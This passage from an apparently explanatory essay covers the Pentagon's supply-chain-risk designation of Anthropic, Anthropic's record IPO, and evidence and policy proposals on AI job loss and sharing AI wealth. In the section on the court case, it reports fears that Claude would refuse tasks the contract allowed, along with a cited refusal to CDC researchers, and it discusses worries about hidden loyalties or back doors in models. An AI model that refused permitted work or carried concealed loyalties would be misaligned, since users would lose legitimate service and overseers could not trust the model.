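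The Washington court refused to suspend the designation in April after weighing one company's financial losses against the prospect of judges managing military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. He accepted that the company might have noble intentions but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

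The majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The refusal looks less alarming in Lin's account, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

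Michael's memo had warned of hidden biases and back doors, which are close to what Forethought means by hidden loyalties. The worry is legitimate, because a hidden loyalty would enter during training, even though Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery. But the same is true of every lab's models, and a limit that a company puts in its contract is disclosed. Excluding the lab that stated its limits openly does little to protect the Pentagon from one that conceals them, and auditing every supplier's models would do more.

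Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force.

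### Who should decide how an army uses AI

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should direct the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. Michael said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if officials called for permission at the time, but an officer under fire can't wait for a company to respond.

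This is a serious argument, and people who worry about concentrated power should recognise it. Amodei has said that nobody elected him, and the coups report counts the heads of labs among the people most likely to seize power. If Anthropic were the only company able to supply such a model, its terms of service could give it a veto over national defence.

The Pentagon had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many to choose from, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to one. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked. A company that turns down a job has much less power than one that takes over its customer's decisions, and the government could protect itself from a refusal without punishing the company.

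"All lawful uses" is also a weaker standard than it sounds. The executive branch usually decides first whether its own surveillance is lawful, and people can't challenge surveillance in court if they don't know about it. Congress, which is also elected, could write both of Anthropic's limits into law. A statute would bind every supplier and every later administration, whereas Anthropic's terms protect people only while the Pentagon chooses to use Claude.

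### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic kept its limits and drew public attention to them, but there is no good evidence that it prevented surveillance or autonomous weapons. Harris and Cho note that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. After the talks collapsed, the armed forces also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war, according to CNBC reporting repeated in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

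Competition between labs makes this kind of refusal less effective. If each of eight suppliers had an independent 50 percent chance of refusing a request, all eight would have to refuse to block it, which would happen only about 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a single supplier. Having several labs is a better protection against a chief executive who wants too much power, because rivals can resist him. It hinders a government that wants too much power only if the labs refuse together or the law supports them.

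The punishment was expensive but did not ruin Anthropic. The company told the court that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. Harris and Cho also report a surge in public use of Claude. A smaller lab that depended on defence work might not have survived. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

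That is a problem for one of Forethought's main safeguards, limits written into government contracts. The report favoured these because a government can't change an agreed contract on its own. But it can still refuse to renew the contract, or punish a lab that resists its demands as a warning to others. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor.

The dispute also affected companies that took no part in it. Federal contractors that rely on Claude still face legal risk and disruption, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not involved in weapons or surveillance.

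## Anthropic's stock-market listing: who gains and who loses

Less than two months after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, Anthropic sold shares to the general public for the first time, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at a price that made Anthropic's founders and early investors enormously rich. Most people own little or none of the company, but many could lose work to its products or lose savings if AI shares fall.

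### What Anthropic sold

Anthropic and its seven founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO, surpasses SpaceX*. Technology companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. The banks running the IPO then exercised an option to buy more shares, bringing the public sale to $93.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

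Nearly all the money from the listing went to the company. The founders sold about 23.6 million shares for almost $2 billion, or roughly $280 million each. A later filing showed that Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold 3.37 million shares the day after the debut. That is a seventh of the founders' total, so those shares were probably part of the 23.6 million.

The usually quoted valuation of $1.5 trillion includes shares that employees may receive later. Without them, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion. Both figures apply the offer price to every share, although the public bought less than a tenth of the company. If all the owners tried to sell at once, they would get much less than either amount.

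The price also fell quickly. Shares opened at $111.50 and ended the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), a report from NPR, which Anthropic helps to fund. On 24 November they traded at $82.78. A $10,000 investment at the opening price had lost about $2,600 in less than a week.

OpenAI has no stock-market price yet. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March, and Bloomberg reported in September that it was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman postponed its listing, probably until 2027, after the Hugging Face incident.

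### Who owns the company

Anthropic's two largest disclosed shareholders are Amazon, with 14.7 percent, and Google, with 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. At the offer price, those stakes were worth roughly $160 billion and $150 billion. Neither stake carries voting rights. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its share to 23.8 percent if it converted them all, but an ownership cap currently prevents that.

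Amazon and Google also earn money from Anthropic as suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi. Both companies could therefore make money from Anthropic even if its shares fell, as long as it could still pay them.

The prospectus does not name smaller holders, so figures for their stakes are press estimates. Another Asianet Newsable article reports that Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, turned about $1 billion into more than $14 billion. GIC, which invests the Singaporean government's reserves, has put in about $4.5 billion. Singaporeans, unlike most of the world's people, therefore have a small stake through their public finances.

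Anthropic's employees also own shares, and many will become millionaires. The company has only about 5,300 employees, and thezvi estimates its annual revenue at more than $6.6 million per employee.

### What the founders and the company promise to give

The founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. At the opening price it was worth about $150 billion, so its value can change by tens of billions of dollars with the share price, even if the pledge itself stays the same.

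However, Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable and gives neither dates nor recipients, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. The founders may also use donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants. American law gives donors a tax deduction when they put money into such a fund but sets no deadline for passing it on to a working charity.

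Taxpayers bear part of the cost of such gifts. In the United States, donors of shares generally owe no capital gains tax on them. If the founders instead sold $112 billion of shares that had cost them almost nothing, they would owe nearly $27 billion in federal tax at the top rate of 23.8 percent. Donating the shares lets the founders, rather than Congress, decide how that money is spent. But they could also keep the shares and owe no tax on the gains, so the public may still be better off if they donate.

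In October Anthropic promised a further 5 percent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund. The fund may receive another 2 percent each time the company's value rises 50 percent above an undisclosed baseline, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. With the founders' pledge and a programme that matches employees' donations, about a fifth of the company would go to public purposes. Anthropic would own the fund, and its board would decide whether to add shares.

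Anthropic has suggested the fund might make "direct distributions to specific populations", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public. That would at least make people owners, though many would probably sell quickly, and someone would still have to decide who should receive the shares.

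Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the leading American AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, equal to about 6 percent of the roughly $590 billion Americans gave to charity in 2024. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Even if these donors do give the money away, a gift to fight malaria may save many lives without compensating people harmed by AI, such as those who lost their jobs to it.

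### Savers who never chose to invest

Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, on 21 December. JPMorgan expects funds that automatically copy the index to need about $12.7 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to Dagens PS's *Börsjättarna måste köpa Anthropic*. More than $800 billion is invested in these funds, so a saver with $10,000 in one would own about $160 of Anthropic and would lose about $80 if the shares halved in value.

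Her exposure to AI as a whole is much larger. Many of the other companies in the index sell chips, build data centres or own part of Anthropic. For every $1,000 of Amazon shares in a fund, about $50 reflects Amazon's stake in Anthropic. The Nasdaq fell more than 11 percent between early October and the listing, and a fall that size in her fund would cost her $1,100.

Who takes these gains and losses depends on the type of retirement plan. In an individual retirement account, the saver takes both. If an employer promises a fixed pension, the employer has to make up any shortfall, and for teachers or police officers, taxpayers can end up paying for it.

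Index funds give some ordinary people a stake in AI's success, but ownership is unequal. The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances found that about 58 percent of American families owned stock, including through retirement accounts, and rich families own most of it by value. A graduate looking for a first job usually owns very little stock.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence of harm is for those graduates. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In the first version of the study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published a year earlier, the gap was 13 percent.

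That first version used monthly payroll records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It ranked occupations by how much of their work AI could do, then compared employment at different ages as the technology spread. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people used AI mostly to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

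The 19 percent is a gap between groups, not a count of dismissals. If employment in the comparison jobs had grown by 10 percent, a 19 percent gap would mean employment in the exposed jobs had fallen by about 11 percent. Some of that fall could come from firms hiring fewer people without dismissing anyone. The title of the August update begins "No Widespread Displacement".

Interest rates are the main alternative explanation. Job advertisements for software developers were already falling in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, as the Federal Reserve raised rates and technology firms ended their rapid pandemic hiring. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing jobs within the same firm in the same month, so that a shock to the whole company would affect all the jobs being compared. Their result also held when they left out technology firms. But a company short of money may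 cut junior programmers before junior receptionists, and their method would not fully separate such cuts from the effect of AI.

Other researchers found no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they ruled out average changes in either pay or hours larger than about 2 percent. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet spread, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT.

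These results can be consistent with Stanford's. If young people in the most exposed jobs make up 1.5 percent of the workforce, a 19 percent shortfall among them is less than 0.3 percent of all jobs, which a national measure could easily miss. The Danish study mainly followed people already in those occupations, at a time when AI agents could do much less. There is good evidence of a gap among young Americans, but weaker evidence that AI caused all of it.

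Much larger numbers often include more than job losses. The head of the International Monetary Fund said in October that AI would augment, downgrade or eliminate about 40 percent of jobs, a total that includes people whose work gets better.

### The intelligence curse

In their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that people who lose their work could also lose their bargaining power, much as Ball and Forethought do. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of oil-rich governments to neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine apply the idea to companies as well as governments.

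A government might spend $150,000 on a child's schooling and later collect $400,000 in tax on her wages. If AI cut her wages and the tax on them by three-quarters, the government would collect only $100,000, which is $50,000 less than it spent. It might still pay for her schooling because voters want it or because education is good in itself, but it would no longer have a financial reason to. Drago and Laine expect companies to replace junior staff first and then work upwards. The Stanford gap is roughly what the start of that process would look like, though a weak job market could also produce such a gap.

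Pensioners do not fit the argument well. Most do not work, but democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway had strong institutions before it found oil and has used the oil revenue for its citizens. Political scientists also disagree about whether the resource curse exists. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own earlier histories and found that relying on oil or minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian.

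Drago and Laine can reply that pensioners live among millions of workers whom the state still needs, and that Norway still needed people to run its police force, despite its oil. No country has yet had a government that needs hardly anybody. But their argument depends on AI replacing most human labour, which is far beyond anything in the employment data. They want to prevent that outcome by defending against AI's worst dangers without centralising control, building AI that makes people more productive, and strengthening democratic institutions.

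### Do low prices share the gains?

Optimists reply that competition will pass most of AI's benefits to its users. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the total value of their innovations in the United States since 1948. Most of the rest reached consumers, mainly through lower prices. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen steeply, which suggests that something similar is happening with AI.

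Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, set out OpenAI's version of this view. They want everyone to have affordable access to AI, and compare this to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. The comparison partly undermines their case, because in the mid-1930s most city homes had electricity but only about one farm in ten did. Utilities saw little profit in long rural lines, and farmers' cooperatives built many of them with the help of federal loans, available from 1935. Altman and Pachocki write that everyone should have a meaningful share in AI's prosperity, but do not explain how people would get it, apart from having access to AI.

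Cheap AI also helps people unevenly. Suppose it saves 20 households $2,500 a year each and eliminates one job paying $40,000 a year. The households gain $50,000 in total, so they could compensate the worker and still be better off. But nothing in the market makes them do so, and her own savings on software would not cover her rent.

Low prices also reduce the money available for the founders' pledges. Anthropic warned investors that cheaper open-weight models could force its prices down. That would be good for users but bad for shareholders and for any charity waiting to receive shares.

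### Ways to share the money

| Mechanism | Who pays | Who decides how to use the money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | A company with extraordinary profits | Whoever the agreement names | Pays little unless profits become enormous |
| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers, or companies that hand over shares | A government or public trustees | The government profits from the labs it regulates |
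| Taxes on AI companies or capital gains | Companies or investors | A legislature | Profits and owners can move abroad |
| Wage insurance | A government or insurance fund | Rules set in advance | Does little for people who never had a job |
| Collective bargaining over data | Companies that train models | The people who supplied the data | One person's data is worth very little |
| Founders' pledges and company funds | Shareholders | The donors or the company | Outsiders have no right to the money |
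| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation, from its shares | The foundation's directors | Value depends on OpenAI's success |

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020. Under it, a company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became very large compared with the world economy. In their illustrative schedule, the company would give nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, and 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent. If world output is $120 trillion, payments start above $120 billion in annual profit, and a company earning $2.4 trillion would give about $250 billion.

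Anthropic would owe nothing under the promise today, because its adjusted operating income in the first half of 2026, $1.6 billion, was too low to trigger a payment. That should make the promise easier to obtain. But the public would also receive nothing if many people lost their jobs to AI without any one company becoming profitable enough to have to pay.

A public wealth fund would own shares on behalf of citizens. Alaska invests part of its oil income in such a fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. A fund that owned shares in AI labs would create a conflict of interest, because the government would also regulate the labs. If a government owned 10 percent of a lab worth $1.5 trillion, and blocking a dangerous model cut the lab's value by a fifth, the decision would cost the government $30 billion.

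In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei relies more on ordinary government. He expects AI to bring both rapid growth and severe inequality, making wealth harder to share than to create. He starts with better statistics on lost jobs, incentives for employers to keep staff, training grants and wage insurance. If the loss of work is large and permanent, he would consider a basic income funded by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which could give each person some investments.

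His wage insurance would pay workers the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. Somebody whose salary fell from $60,000 to $45,000 would receive $15,000 a year. A 22-year-old who cannot find a first job has no previous salary to insure, and an incentive to keep existing staff would not help her either. Those two measures would not help many of the people in the Stanford study, though training and a basic income could.

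Capital gains taxes also have a gap, because American investors generally owe nothing until they sell, and if they die first, their heirs can usually avoid tax on the gain up to that point. Unless Congress also changed that rule, raising the rate would bring in less than you would expect from the size of these fortunes. Amodei deserves some credit for suggesting taxes that he and his company would pay, but the essay gives no rates.

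Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018 that people should bargain over their data through organisations similar to unions, because a lab can ignore one person who withholds her writing but not several million. Authors have already done something similar through a class action over pirated copies of their books, which Anthropic agreed in 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. But the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the case gives much less leverage to people whose work a lab obtained legally. That leverage may shrink further as labs train more in virtual environments that their own engineers build.

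### The OpenAI Foundation's stake per person

The OpenAI Foundation received a 26 percent stake in OpenAI in October 2025. At the reported valuation of $1.4 trillion, that stake would be worth $364 billion, or about $44 for each of the world's 8.3 billion people. OpenAI has raised a lot of money since then, which has probably reduced the foundation's percentage. A 22 percent stake would be worth about $37 per person.

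The foundation does not plan to send everyone $44. Its stake is in shares, and selling them all quickly would lower their price. If it spent 5 percent of their value each year, that would be about $2 a person. Spending the money on those who need it most would do far more good than splitting it equally. Shared among 700 million of the world's poorest people, the stake would be worth $520 each, about six months' income for someone living on $3 a day.

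The calculation also leaves out what people gain from using ChatGPT, any tax OpenAI pays, and the harm AI causes. As compensation for that harm, $44 could be too much for one person and far too little for another. But the calculation does show that even a very large charitable stake amounts to little per person when divided among everyone in the world.

Giving away all of OpenAI, at $1.4 trillion, would provide only about $170 for each person on Earth. The world's workers earn roughly $60 trillion a year, and a 5 percent annual return on all of OpenAI would equal about a tenth of one percent of that. If AI ever eliminated a large part of workers' income, most of the money to replace it would have to come from taxing the far larger group of companies and investors that gained from no longer paying those wages.
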